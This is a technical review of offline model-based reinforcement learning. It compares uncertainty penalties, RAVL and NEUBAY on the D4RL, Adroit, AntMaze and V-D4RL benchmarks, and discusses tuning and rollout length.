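The plane has perfect dynamics by construction, so it can't show which problem matters more with a learned model. To find out, Sims and colleagues trained SAC without a penalty in models learned from D4RL data, and the predicted values rose above $10^{10}$. With γ = 0.99, a constant reward produces a value 100 times its size, so if the policy had reached these values by finding places where the model predicts enormous rewards, the average reward per step would have been about $10^8$.

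The imagined rewards were close to the true ones. They averaged 4.89 per step on halfcheetah-medium, 2.37 on hopper-medium-replay and 3.96 on walker2d-medium-expert, compared with true rewards of 5.01, 2.44 and 3.96. A reward of 5 at every step would be worth 500 in total, so the rest of the predicted value must have come from the critic.

That rules out inflated rewards as the cause of the explosion, but it doesn't show that the models were harmless. If a hopper model wrongly predicts that the robot will stay upright, the reward at each step still looks normal. The error is in how long those rewards continue, which averages over short rollouts would hardly reveal.

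A later experiment by Ni and colleagues, using learned models, supports this explanation. Their method has no penalty and ends a rollout when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds a threshold, set at a quantile of its disagreement on the dataset. A lower threshold removes the least reliable predictions but also shortens the rollouts. As they lowered it from the maximum to the 99.9th, 99th and 90th percentiles, the average score on the twelve locomotion datasets fell from 80.1 to 69.6, 45.1 and 22.5. In the runs that collapsed, the predicted values were far above the real returns. If model error had been the main problem, lower thresholds should have improved the scores.

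### RAVL: pessimism about values

Sims and colleagues remove the penalty on the dynamics and make the critic pessimistic instead. Their method, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), trains $N$ critics on the rollouts, all towards the same target:

$$Q_n(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \min_{i=1,\dots,N} Q_i\big(s',\pi(s')\big), \qquad n = 1,\dots,N.$$

This is essentially SAC-N's target, and RAVL also uses EDAC's diversity loss, but the training data differ. SAC-N's and EDAC's critics train only on recorded actions, so they disagree when the policy departs from the behavior policy. RAVL's critics also train on rollouts whose actions were chosen by the current or a recent policy, so they have trained on actions like the policy's wherever a rollout continues. They should therefore disagree mainly about states where rollouts only end. On the plane, the spread of their predictions was much higher in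 the edge-of-reach band than in the area it encloses.

RAVL should thus leave the policy freer than EDAC to depart from the recorded behavior. The halfcheetah results fit this, as RAVL scored 78.7 to EDAC's 65.9 on the medium data and 74.9 to 61.3 on medium-replay. EDAC did better on hopper-medium, scoring 101.6 to RAVL's 90.6. Over the twelve standard locomotion datasets, RAVL averaged 77.3, EDAC 76.0 and MOBILE 80.0.

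Ten critics were enough on every dataset except hopper-medium-expert, which needed 30. Sims and colleagues estimate that RAVL takes about 70% less time to train than MOBILE, mostly because it converges in a third as many epochs on all but the medium-expert datasets.

With the simulator in place of the learned model, RAVL's average over the nine datasets in the first table rose from 93.8 to 96.0. However, Sims and colleagues retuned the weight of the diversity loss for the simulator, raising it from 1 to 200 on walker2d-medium-expert. The result shows that RAVL can work with perfect dynamics, but not that someone who had tuned it for a poor model could switch to a better one without retuning, which is the situation they worry about for the older methods.

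### Which existing methods does this cover?

Sims and colleagues write that all existing methods with a dynamics penalty, including MOReL, fail under the true dynamics. They argue that these methods are identical once the penalty is zero. That holds for methods like MOPO and MOBILE, which use the same short rollouts and both train with SAC, but MOReL differs in both respects.

With MOReL, Kidambi and colleagues planned over 400 or 500 steps. MOReL improves its policy with a policy-gradient method, which can learn from the rewards in those long rollouts without relying on a critic's value after a few steps. Ni and colleagues point out that MOReL's heavy penalty for reaching uncertain regions also prevents bootstrapping there, and they say this is why it can use such long rollouts. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly distinguishes MOPO, which gets its best results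 from short rollouts, from MOReL, which is supposed to work without cutting rollouts very short.

With a perfect model, MOReL would never stop a rollout because of ensemble disagreement, so it would train on long rollouts in the simulator, much as an online algorithm does. There is no obvious reason for it to collapse. Sims and colleagues didn't run MOReL with a perfect model, so their experiment doesn't show that it fails.

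Their similar claim about COMBO is doubtful for another reason. COMBO's penalty doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, so it doesn't vanish when the simulator replaces the learned model. The penalty might still be too weak to prevent the collapse, but testing that would need a separate experiment.

MOReL also tests model error with long rollouts. In a hopper experiment, Kidambi and colleagues varied the disagreement threshold at which a rollout stops, which they set relative to the largest disagreement on the dataset. They added no negative reward here, but when a rollout stopped, the policy still lost the rewards it would have earned later.

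| Disagreement at which rollouts stop | Return in the model | Real return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × the dataset's largest | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 × | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 × | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1 × | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5 × | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| never | 3,656 | 2,810 |

Without the rule, the return in the model was 30% higher than the real one. This is ordinary model exploitation, and the gap is tiny compared with the values above $10^{10}$ that SAC's critic predicted with short rollouts. But it reduced real performance, and stopping when disagreement reached the dataset's maximum raised the real return by 28%. Disagreement worked here as Kidambi and colleagues had intended. However, this is one experiment on one robot, and the strictest threshold did worse than no rule.

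### Did the penalties work by accident?

Sims and colleagues write that existing penalties "accidentally address the edge-of-reach problem". In the corridor, suppose the dynamics models disagree about the move from position 1 to position 2. If the resulting penalty exceeds 49.5, moving right looks worse than staying, so the policy avoids the untrained value. The penalty would have this effect even if all the models predicted the move correctly on average.

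Their direct evidence is a correlation between MOPO's penalty and the variance of RAVL's critics, with coefficients of 0.49 on hopper-medium-replay, 0.43 on walker2d-medium-expert and 0.27 on halfcheetah-medium. These correlations are modest, since a straight line fitted to MOPO's penalty would explain about 24%, 18% and 7% of the variation in the critics' variance.

Lu and colleagues had found that the same penalty correlates with the model's real errors. The two findings are compatible because the dynamics models make larger errors far from the data, and the critics have had less training there, so a penalty that grows with distance from the data will correlate with both. We can't tell from either correlation which of the two problems the penalty solves.

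The interventions are better evidence. RAVL does nearly as well as MOBILE on D4RL locomotion without a dynamics penalty, so those scores don't depend on penalizing model error directly. The penalty may help mainly by accident, because it keeps the policy away from untrained values. Its accuracy as a measure of model error should then matter less, which could explain why, in earlier work, MOPO scored little better with a penalty equal to the model's true error than with its heuristic one.

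But the claim doesn't extend to every setting. Sims and colleagues grant that the models for the main benchmarks are unusually accurate, that model error is a separate problem, and that RAVL could be combined with a dynamics penalty where model error matters. They combined the two on V-D4RL, a benchmark in which observations are images, and kept the penalty on disagreement between dynamics models because removing it made the results worse. RAVL averaged 37.6 there, compared with 35.5 for the method it modifies.

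Longer rollouts also make model error more important. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes a trade-off in which short rollouts accumulate the critic's biases through repeated bootstrapping, while long rollouts accumulate the model's errors. Ni and colleagues cite ADM-v2, a recent method whose rollouts last the whole episode. It benefits most from long rollouts when its uncertainty penalty is strong, and very long rollouts can lower its scores when the penalty is light. Since these rollouts hardly need the critic's value estimate at the end, the penalty presumably addresses model error.

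An experiment with short rollouts could separate the two effects by applying MOPO's penalty only to the last step of each rollout in one version, and only to the earlier steps in another. If the penalty mainly protects the critic from untrained values, penalizing only the last step should keep most of the benefit. The rollouts would need to be at least several steps long, because the two effects can't be separated in one-step rollouts.

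Sims and colleagues warn that penalized methods will break as dynamics models improve, but moderate improvements haven't had that effect so far. MOBILE's average score rose when it used VIPO's more accurate models, because the ensemble members' predictions still differed enough to produce a penalty. The risk is that the penalty will shrink faster than the critic's need for it. A user with only a dataset would have trouble noticing this, because more accurate predictions on held-out data would look like progress.

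## On which benchmarks do penalized methods still fail, and how are they tuned?

A penalized method can score badly because its penalty is too weak or too strong, or for reasons unrelated to the penalty. If the penalty is too weak, the policy exploits errors in the model or critic, and its predicted value rises far above its real return. If the penalty is too strong, the policy avoids good unseen actions, and its predicted value falls below its real return. Sometimes the networks never learn the task from the data, and then no penalty weight will help.

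These failures can produce similar scores. An and colleagues give both predicted values and real returns for the walker2d-expert experiment in which they rewarded the critics for disagreeing about recorded actions:

| Version | Average predicted value | Real return |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for disagreement, weight 50 | overflow | 511 |
| Reward for disagreement, weight 100 | −95 | 20 |
| Reward for disagreement, weight 200 | −929 | 368 |
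| EDAC | 392 | 5,236 |

All three weights ruined the policy. At 50, the values grew until the computer could no longer represent them, which is exploitation at its most extreme. At 100 and 200, the values were far too low. (Predicted values are discounted and returns are not. A return of 5,236 over 1,000 steps is about 5.2 per step, worth roughly 520 with γ = 0.99, so EDAC's prediction of 392 is moderately pessimistic.)

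Benchmark papers rarely report predicted values alongside their scores. Without those values, readers can check whether constraining the policy more strongly raises the score. If it does, the penalty was probably too weak.

### Adroit: few demonstrations and unstable results

An and colleagues trained each method on the Adroit hand tasks for 200,000 steps. The CQL scores below are from their own runs.

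| Dataset | Imitation | CQL | SAC-N | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pen-human | 25.8 | 35.2 | 9.5 | 52.1 |
| pen-cloned | 38.3 | 27.2 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| hammer-human | 3.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| hammer-cloned | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| door-human | 2.8 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 10.7 |
| door-cloned | 0.0 | 2.4 | −0.3 | 9.6 |
| relocate-human | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| relocate-cloned | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

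SAC-N did much worse than imitation on pen-human, possibly because that dataset has only 5,000 transitions. EDAC's diversity loss raised the score. It should have lowered the score further if SAC-N had been too pessimistic, so it is more likely that SAC-N's policy exploited overestimated Q-values.

The hammer, door and relocate datasets are of little use for judging penalties, because every method scores close to zero or not far above it. The networks can represent the door and hammer skills, though. In *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) trained ReBRAC, their imitation-based method, on the cloned data and then continued training it online. Its score rose from 0.4 to 104.9 on the door task and from 4.1 to 131.2 on the hammer task. The offline data lacked information about these tasks that a penalty cannot supply.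 On relocate the score reached only 12.3, so that task may be hard for other reasons too.

EDAC's success on pen-human did not recur in the reruns for the CORL library, where Tarasov and colleagues got 5.1 from EDAC and 71.0 from plain imitation. Even EDAC's original score of 52.1 would count as a failure against that stronger baseline. Different settings probably explain much of the drop. An and colleagues used a diversity weight of 1,000 on pen-human, whereas CORL lists a weight of 1 for every dataset except two locomotion ones.

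The same reruns show how far a policy can decline during training. On pen-human, SAC-N's best policies averaged 56.5 and its final ones 6.9. Some of that gap is luck, since the best of many noisy tests tends to overstate performance. Imitation, which has no critic to exploit, also fell, from 99.7 to 71.0. SAC-N's drop of 50 points was larger than imitation's 29, and the difference may be partly due to SAC-N's policies exploiting errors in the critic.

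Results for the same algorithm on Adroit's expert data can reverse between implementations. In their ReBRAC paper, Tarasov and colleagues list EDAC scores for comparison that come from the earlier paper introducing RORL, a variant of SAC-N that smooths the critics around recorded state-action pairs.

| Dataset | EDAC, CORL runs | EDAC, RORL paper's runs | RORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| pen-expert | −1.6 | 122.8 | 130.3 |
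| door-expert | 106.3 | −0.3 | 104.9 |
| hammer-expert | 28.5 | 0.2 | 132.2 |

EDAC can solve both pen-expert and door-expert, since it solved each of them in one set of runs. The CORL average on hammer-expert has a standard deviation of 49.0 over four runs, which is what one success at about 113 and three scores near zero would give. In that case, a single training run would most likely fail.

### Expert data on the walking robots

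Penalized methods can also fail on locomotion, where they have their best results, if the data comes only from an expert. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, rewrote ten algorithms in a common style and ran each five times:

| Method | halfcheetah-expert | hopper-expert | walker2d-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 93.0 | 109.5 | 108.5 |
| SAC-N | 98.8 | 93.8 | 3.2 |
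| EDAC | 2.3 | 4.9 | 79.0 |
| MOPO | 62.7 | 2.2 | 55.5 |
| MOReL | 43.0 | 10.6 | 19.4 |

In An and colleagues' own experiments, SAC-N and EDAC scored above 105 on all three datasets. Training time may explain some of the difference, since Zheng's rerun of EDAC also collapsed on halfcheetah-expert after one million steps instead of three million.

These failures look more like exploitation than excess pessimism. A policy that avoids unseen actions stays close to the recorded ones, which here come from an expert, so it should do well. This argument isn't conclusive, because penalties that build up over many steps can also ruin a policy, as they apparently did in the run with a predicted value of −929. Exploitation also fits the explanation from Ghasemipour and colleagues that critics trained on data without mistakes may all fail to detect one.

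The usual averages over nine or twelve locomotion datasets hide this failure, which a practitioner with good demonstrations would meet immediately.

### Zeros on AntMaze

In the CORL runs, SAC-N with 25 critics and EDAC with 10 finished training with a success rate of zero on all six AntMaze datasets. Imitation succeeded in 55% of attempts in the smallest maze. The best policies from any point in training also scored zero, except for EDAC's 42.5% in the smallest maze. The ReBRAC paper also reports zeros for both methods in the medium and large mazes, but it cites CORL for them and shares some of its authors, so it isn't independent evidence.

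SAC-N can do well on maze tasks. In the same set of experiments, it had the highest average score of ten methods on Maze2d, where a point rather than a legged robot moves through the maze. SAC-N averaged 141.3, ReBRAC 96.8 and imitation 1.1.

Choices that have nothing to do with an ensemble can ruin a method on AntMaze. Tarasov and colleagues removed ReBRAC's components one at a time:

| Version of ReBRAC | Average AntMaze score |
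|---|---|
| Complete | 75.3 |
| Discount factor 0.99 instead of 0.999 | 21.0 |
| One hidden layer fewer | 18.1 |
| No imitation term in the policy's objective | 0.1 |
| No layer normalization in the critic | 0.0 |

The discount factor matters because an episode can last 1,000 steps. A reward that far away shrinks to about 0.00004 of its value with γ = 0.99, but keeps more than a third of it with γ = 0.999. The failure with γ = 0.99 is therefore a failure to learn the task, since the reward signal hardly reaches the start of the maze. The zero score without layer normalization more likely comes from the policy exploiting the critic's errors, because layer normalization limits how wildly the critic extrapolates.

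SAC-N and EDAC had neither the higher discount factor nor layer normalization in these runs, but that alone doesn't explain their failure. MSG solves these mazes with independent targets, and it also lacks both, according to the comparison in the ReBRAC paper. Whether a method needs them evidently depends on the rest of its design.

We therefore can't tell from this evidence which failure the zeros represent. We could tell by checking the critics' predictions, since every true value lies between 0 and 1 if the only reward is 1 at the goal.

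RORL, which is derived from SAC-N, did much better. It averaged 65.2 over the six datasets, although it scored only 16.3 and 41.0 in the large mazes.

### Dynamics models outside locomotion

MOPO, MOReL and COMBO fail more broadly. Jackson and colleagues tested them on six datasets outside locomotion: three pen datasets, a large Maze2d, a large AntMaze, and a kitchen where a robot arm has to complete several chores. None of the three ranked above sixth out of ten algorithms on any of these datasets, and none beat imitation, however many trained policies Jackson and colleagues could test before choosing one. (COMBO doesn't use disagreement, so the trouble isn't confined to that kind of penalty.)

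The original D4RL results for all three methods cover only locomotion, and Jackson and colleagues drew their settings from the ranges recommended in those papers. Their test shows that the methods don't transfer with settings from those ranges. Better settings may exist, though Lu and colleagues' search on Adroit suggests that tuning has limits.

The policy optimizer is a weak point as well as the dynamics models. Jackson and colleagues kept MOPO's way of generating rollouts but trained the policy with ReBRAC's optimizer, which includes an imitation term. The combination, MoBRAC, did better than the other model-based methods on six of nine datasets and tied with MOPO on the rest. This suggests that the models were of some use on those six datasets, unless the imitation term alone produced the gains.

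Jackson and colleagues point out that many model-based results on locomotion also benefit from a hand-coded version of the real environment's rule for when an episode ends. A hopper model, for example, doesn't have to learn when the robot has fallen, because the program decides that from the predicted state. The researchers followed this practice so that results would be comparable, but they call it unrealistic. The published scores are probably too optimistic for a machine whose failure conditions nobody has written down.

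The dynamics models seem to be a larger part of the problem on NeoRL's narrow data than on D4RL, since using VIPO's models improved MOBILE more on NeoRL.

### Learning from images

V-D4RL, the benchmark with camera images, shows most clearly which kind of data suits a penalized model. The baseline results include LOMPO and Offline DV2, another latent-space method that penalizes disagreement between dynamics models. The table averages the scores that Tarasov and colleagues list for a walking and a running robot in the ReBRAC paper:

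| Data | Imitation | LOMPO | Offline DV2 | ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 1.0 | 16.7 | 30.2 | 14.4 |
| medium-replay | 20.8 | 35.5 | 59.1 | 44.2 |
| medium | 46.3 | 29.9 | 25.7 | 55.8 |
| medium-expert | 52.6 | 25.6 | 27.2 | 75.5 |
| expert | 79.5 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 58.5 |

Offline DV2 scores highest of these methods on the two varied kinds of data and lowest on expert data, where its score falls from 59.1 to 7.9 even though the recorded behavior is much better. Expert data covers only a narrow range of states, while varied data shows the results of many different actions. When a model is trained only on expert data, its predictions outside that range are guesses, including its predicted images of a robot losing its balance.

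A well-calibrated penalty should have kept the policy inside the strip. Either the latent models made similar wrong predictions outside it, or they were too inaccurate even inside it for the policy to learn from them, and the scores don't show which.

On a third robot, a walking humanoid, the penalized methods scored at most 0.2 on any dataset, while imitation reached 18.8. CQL did hardly better, scoring at most 1.6. Seeing a humanoid's balance in small images may have been too hard for these networks, in which case the penalty did not contribute to the failure.

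Over all 15 V-D4RL datasets, LOMPO averaged 15.6, Offline DV2 20.0 and imitation 30.3. Despite its low average, LOMPO did learn to close a drawer with a physical robot, so a penalized model can still be useful outside simulation, although one task doesn't show that it works in general.

### Cliffs in the data

Data density can change abruptly even in a dataset with good overall coverage, and Liu and colleagues found existing penalties inaccurate near such changes. Under the count-based bound they build on, model error can be ten times as large for a state-action pair recorded once as for one recorded 100 times.

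Suppose the data is dense around one state-action pair and sparse around a neighboring one, but the penalty rises only gradually between them. The penalty is then too large on the dense side, where the policy avoids actions whose results the data shows well, and too small on the sparse side, where the policy can exploit the model's errors. Changing the penalty weight λ would reduce one problem only by making the other worse.

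Liu and colleagues place more emphasis on wasted knowledge. The waste is greatest where the edge falls on something important, such as the endpoint of a navigation task. They also note that cliffs are hard to locate because nobody knows the true density behind a dataset.

The improvements from the paper's own penalty, ScorePen, are consistent with this account but could have another explanation. ScorePen changes the penalty everywhere, and any better measure of unfamiliarity could raise the score. One could test between the two explanations by using the new penalty only near cliffs and the old one elsewhere.

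### Settings chosen in the simulator

Published scores in offline learning depend on many trials of policies, even though the method is meant for settings where such trials are expensive or dangerous. For most of the Adroit tasks, An and colleagues tried EDAC with three ensemble sizes and four diversity weights, which gives 12 combinations. Even with one training run per combination and only ten test episodes per run, this would take 120 episodes in the simulator, compared with the 25 demonstrations in the pen-human dataset.

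The decision to stop training after 200,000 steps also depended on the simulator. An and colleagues stopped every method there because they had seen CQL's score on the pen tasks decline after that point. With only a dataset, they would not have seen the decline.

This matters more for methods that are sensitive to their settings. On the hopper, every EDAC diversity weight that An and colleagues tried from 0.5 to 2 worked well on all but the random data, so a user with similar data could pick 1 and be fairly safe. But An and colleagues used 1,000 on pen-human and 10 on pen-cloned, which involve the same hand and pen. They add that larger weights were also competitive on pen-cloned, and that the smaller one mainly reduced the decline in performance when training went on for longer. Users can't tell from the data in advance whether a new problem resembles hopper-medium or pen-human.

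Model-based methods also need tuning. MOReL stops a rollout when ensemble disagreement passes a threshold, and Jackson and colleagues write that it can use rollouts of about half an episode only after extensive tuning of that threshold. Lu and colleagues set the penalty weight automatically, but their method needs a target size for the penalty instead.

Ensemble methods aren't the only ones tuned in the simulator. ReBRAC has two imitation weights, and Tarasov and colleagues searched 20 combinations of them for each locomotion dataset, with four runs per combination. At ten test episodes per run, that makes 800 episodes, or up to 800,000 simulator steps, compared with a million steps in most of the datasets. The algorithm never trains on the steps from these tests. They then retrained the best combination with ten new random seeds, which removes the advantage of lucky runs, but the choice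 of weights still depends on the simulator.

### What happens when testing is limited

One way to make this dependence visible is to report the score as a function of how many policies the user may test. Tarasov and colleagues did so for three methods without ensemble penalties. They took policies trained with randomly chosen settings and calculated the expected score of the best one in a group:

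| Benchmark | Method | 1 policy | 5 policies | 10 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | IQL | 65.0 | 72.9 | 73.6 |
| Locomotion | ReBRAC | 62.0 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| AntMaze | IQL | 29.8 | 48.7 | 53.2 |
| AntMaze | ReBRAC | 67.9 | 78.3 | 79.9 |
| Adroit | IQL | 53.1 | 53.9 | 54.1 |
| Adroit | ReBRAC | 44.1 | 57.8 | 58.6 |

The third method, TD3+BC, ReBRAC's simpler predecessor, rose from 49.8 to 67.8 on locomotion as the budget grew from one policy to five. The ranking of methods can depend on this budget. IQL is the better choice on locomotion and Adroit for someone who can't test any policies, and ReBRAC is better for someone who can test five. A table of final scores shows performance at a large budget, usually without stating how large.

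Kurenkov and Kolesnikov introduced this kind of reporting in 2022 but, according to Jackson and colleagues, still concluded that imitation learning beat all their baselines. The calculation assumes that testing a policy reveals its true average return, but in practice a test is one episode with a noisy result.

Jackson and colleagues therefore count the test episodes used for tuning. Their protocol defines a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each setting, the same for every dataset. They draw settings at random from these ranges and train 20 policies. Then they simulate a user who has eight of these policies and a limited number of test episodes. For each episode, the user picks a policy by the upper-confidence-bound rule, which favors policies with a high average return and those with few tests. When the episodes run out, the user deploys the policy that looks best,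 and its true average return is the method's score. They repeat the simulation 500 times for each method and dataset.

More testing did not always help. On hopper-medium, some of ReBRAC's policies had a mediocre average score but a higher maximum than the consistently good ones. Jackson and colleagues call these distractor policies. For example, one policy might always score 100, while each distractor scores 105 in 30% of episodes and 40 in the rest. After one episode each, the chance that some distractor looks best is 30% with one distractor, 66% with three and 92% with seven. Each additional policy tested in the first round therefore makes a bad choice more likely, and only retesting the same policies corrects this.

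No method did well everywhere under this protocol. ReBRAC was best for at least one number of episodes on five of the nine datasets and IQL on four, and neither relies on a large ensemble.

A weakness of the protocol is that its results depend on the range from which settings are drawn. For SAC-N, the listed range is 5 to 200 critics, but An and colleagues needed 500 on hopper-medium, one of the nine datasets, so the simulated user could never draw the setting behind the published score. For EDAC's diversity weight, the range is 0 to 1,000. If the draws are spread evenly over that interval, fewer than one in a hundred falls at 5 or below, where all the published locomotion settings lie. The protocol therefore favors methods whose inventors had already narrowed the range in the simulator over those whose inventors explored widely, because it does not count the earlier tests.

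The protocol therefore measures how well a method's recommended settings carry over, more than how well the algorithm could perform. The ensembles' poor results are still not an artifact, because a user who doesn't know whether a task needs a weight of 1 or 1,000 faces the same wide range.

### Choosing a policy from the data alone

If users can't test policies in the environment, they have to choose among them using an estimate computed from the dataset. Jackson and colleagues describe several attempts at such estimates. Paine and colleagues (2020) estimated the performance of trained policies without interacting with the environment, but only for imitation and two critic-based methods that later algorithms have surpassed. Smith and colleagues (2023) first calibrated their estimates on policies whose quality they already knew, which requires having such policies. Konyushkova and colleagues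 (2021) added a limited number of real tests to offline estimation, using a bandit rule to decide which policy to try next.

The critic's own predicted value is the obvious estimate of a policy's return, but exploitation makes it unreliable. Of the four walker2d-expert runs at the start of this section, the run with the highest predicted value is the one that overflowed, and its return was 511. No policy can earn more than the largest reward divided by 1 − γ, so a crude filter that discards any run whose values exceed that limit would have caught it. Of the remaining three runs, EDAC has the highest predicted value and is the right choice.

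The filter can't identify the best of the runs with believable values, and an uncertainty penalty makes those runs harder to compare. Choosing N by the highest predicted value would favor the smallest ensemble, because it subtracts the least, and choosing λ that way would favor the weakest penalty, regardless of how good the policy is. Training a separate critic to judge all the candidates in the same way removes this bias, but that critic still has to estimate the values of the same unfamiliar actions from the same data.

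## Can offline reinforcement learning do without the penalty?

Ni and colleagues built NEUBAY, a method that trains a policy to do well on average across an ensemble of dynamics models, without penalizing actions on which the models disagree. It still uses disagreement to decide when to stop a rollout. On the twelve D4RL locomotion datasets, NEUBAY averaged 80.1, against 83.6 for VIPO, the best method with a penalty. In mazes, it did far worse than the best method.

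### Trying the unseen arm

The case for averaging starts with the two slot-machine arms described earlier. The dataset contains 1,000 pulls of an arm that pays out half the time and none of the other arm. Ni and colleagues trained an ensemble to predict the payoffs, then used it to train policies for episodes of 100 pulls.

For some of these policies, the disagreement between the models was subtracted from the reward. Their predictions differ far more for the unseen arm, so a large enough penalty always makes that arm look worse than the recorded one. The penalized policy then pulls the recorded arm 100 times, whatever the other arm's true reward is.

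The policy without a penalty plays each training episode against a single model from the ensemble. The unseen arm is better in some models and worse in others. The policy has a memory, so it can learn to pull the unseen arm a few times and then stay with whichever arm gives more reward. It does the same on the real machine, with no further training.

Suppose the policy without a penalty tests the unseen arm ten times and then always chooses the better arm. If the unseen arm pays out 1% of the time, the episode yields about 45 payouts, compared with 50 from always pulling the known arm. If the unseen arm pays out 99% of the time, the episode yields 99. In tests with five payout rates between 0.01 and 0.99, the policy without a penalty earned slightly less than the penalized one when the unseen arm was worse, and clearly more when it was better.

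The example suits averaging in two ways. First, a bad pull loses only half a payout on average, whereas a robot that falls may not get a second attempt. Second, the models' predictions for the unseen arm, which come from their random starting weights, happened to range widely on both sides of 0.5. If every model had underrated the arm, the policy would have had no incentive to try it.

### The worst case and the average

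Let $J(\pi,m)$ be the return of policy π in model $m$. A fully pessimistic method looks for the policy with the best worst case, and a Bayesian one looks for the policy with the best average over its belief about $m$:

$$\max_\pi \min_m J(\pi,m) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_m\big[J(\pi,m)\big].$$

An uncertainty penalty lies between the two. Ni and colleagues show this by imagining an adversary who may change the distribution of next states, but pays α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far the distribution has moved). If α is large, the value that the adversary leaves is approximately

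$$\mathbb{E}[V] - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[V]}{2\alpha}.$$

In the earlier example with five equally likely values of 7, 9, 10, 11 and 13, the worst case is 7 and the average is 10. The variance is 4, so the penalized value is 9 when α = 2. A penalized policy therefore prepares for conditions moderately worse than the average conditions a Bayesian policy prepares for.

Lin and colleagues describe their method, PhyB, as Bayesian, but it is not neutral in this sense. It also starts from a belief over models, but then gives more weight to those that predict low values. Lin and colleagues compare it to a pessimistic form of Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a model from its belief and acts as if that model were true.

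Ni and colleagues trace their approach to Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), who argued in *Offline RL Policies Should Be Trained to Be Adaptive* that an offline learner faces a partially observable problem. The agent can see the robot's state but not which of the plausible models is correct. It can learn that only from the history of the episode, so the best policy depends on that history as well as the current state.

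Their algorithm, APE-V, nevertheless trained its critics with SAC-N's minimum, so it remained pessimistic. On the eleven locomotion datasets with published APE-V scores, APE-V averages 72.7 and NEUBAY 82.5. The missing dataset is hopper-medium, where NEUBAY did badly. Several later methods with similar Bayesian ideas also kept a penalty. MoDAP did not, but it changes the models while the policy trains.

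Theory offers some support for averaging. Ni and colleagues prove that on some datasets the Bayesian policy beats the worst-case policy by a definite margin, with a probability of at least one in eight. The proof constructs such a case from two slot machines, so it does not show how common these cases are. It also assumes that the belief gives some weight to the true environment, which an ensemble of neural networks can hardly guarantee for a robot.

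### How NEUBAY trains a policy

NEUBAY trains 128 dynamics models and keeps the 100 that best predict held-out transitions. Each rollout starts from a recorded state, and the policy receives the episode's history up to that state. The algorithm uses one model for the whole rollout. MOPO picks a new model at every step, so a policy with memory would have no fixed model to identify.

At each imagined step, NEUBAY computes the standard deviation of the models' mean predictions. It stops the rollout when this standard deviation exceeds its largest value in the dataset. The rollout also stops at the maximum episode length, or when the usual hand-coded rule ends the episode, for instance because the robot has fallen.

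When the policy reaches an uncertain state, NEUBAY uses the critic to estimate the rest of the return, whereas MOReL penalizes the policy. In NEUBAY, reaching such a state therefore lowers the policy's estimated return only if the critic gives that state a low value.

Long rollouts need models whose errors do not explode. Ni and colleagues therefore put layer normalization inside the models. Each model predicts a change to the current state by multiplying its last hidden layer by a weight matrix $W$. If that layer has $k$ units, normalization gives it a length of $\sqrt{k}$ before the final activation function, which can only shorten it. The mean prediction can therefore move by at most $\sqrt{k}\,\lVert W\rVert$ per step, and after $H$ steps

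$$\lVert \hat s_H - s_0 \rVert \le H\sqrt{k}\,\lVert W\rVert.$$

Layer normalization limits how far a prediction can drift but does not ensure that the prediction is right. In 18 tests that replayed recorded actions in the models, the largest errors exploded in 16 tests without layer normalization and in none with it.

NEUBAY still has some caution built into its critic targets. It trains ten critics and uses the lower prediction of a random pair in each target, which by the earlier formula subtracts about 0.6 standard deviations. Ni and colleagues regard this as a way to stabilize training, not as deliberate pessimism. When they replaced this scheme with standard SAC, the locomotion average fell to 70.3, but SAC also uses the lower of two critics' predictions. No experiment removed the minimum altogether.

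Training also weights recorded data much more heavily than in MOPO. On eleven of the twelve locomotion datasets, the best setting gave recorded transitions 50% or 80% of the weight, compared with MOPO's 5%. Ni and colleagues describe a high share as a softened regularizer, because it limits how much the policy relies on the models.

### Why long rollouts rely less on the critic

Short rollouts need something to restrain the critic's untrained values at their last states, which is the edge-of-reach problem. NEUBAY's answer is to make those values count for less. The Bellman update for the first step of a rollout moves the critic towards

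$$r_1 + \gamma\,Q(h_1,a_1),$$

where $h_1$ is the history after one step. The update for the second step moves $Q(h_1,a_1)$ towards $r_2 + \gamma\,Q(h_2,a_2)$. Substituting this into the first target gives $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 Q(h_2,a_2)$, and after $H$ substitutions the target is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j r_{j+1} + \gamma^H Q(h_H,a_H).$$

All the rewards in the sum come from the model. The critic contributes only the last term, whose weight shrinks as the rollout gets longer. With γ = 0.99, the weight is 0.53 after 64 steps and 0.08 after 256. The algorithm makes only one-step updates, so the longer sum builds up gradually as it repeats them.

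The calculation applies to the first state of a rollout. The final value still has a weight of 0.95 in the target for a state five steps before the end. Averaged over all the states in a 256-step rollout, the weight is about 0.36, compared with 0.97 in a five-step rollout. The final value still matters in the longer rollout, but far fewer of the critic's targets depend on it almost completely.

The price is that the return now depends on the model's rewards hundreds of steps ahead, by which time its states may have drifted a long way from reality. Ni and colleagues tested the trade-off by replacing the stopping rule with fixed lengths. The table gives averages of their individual scores:

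| Rollout length | D4RL locomotion, 12 datasets | NeoRL, 9 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Until disagreement exceeds the dataset's maximum | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 256 steps | 70.6 | 62.8 |
| 10 steps | 24.8 | 23.2 |
| 3 steps | 14.8 | 14.5 |

Rollout length accounts for most of NEUBAY's success. Lengthening rollouts from 10 steps to 256 adds about 46 points on D4RL, and the stopping rule adds another ten there but only two on NeoRL. Even the stopping rule's gains overstate the value of measuring disagreement, because rollouts that use the rule can also run for more than 256 steps. In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of NEUBAY's rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task.

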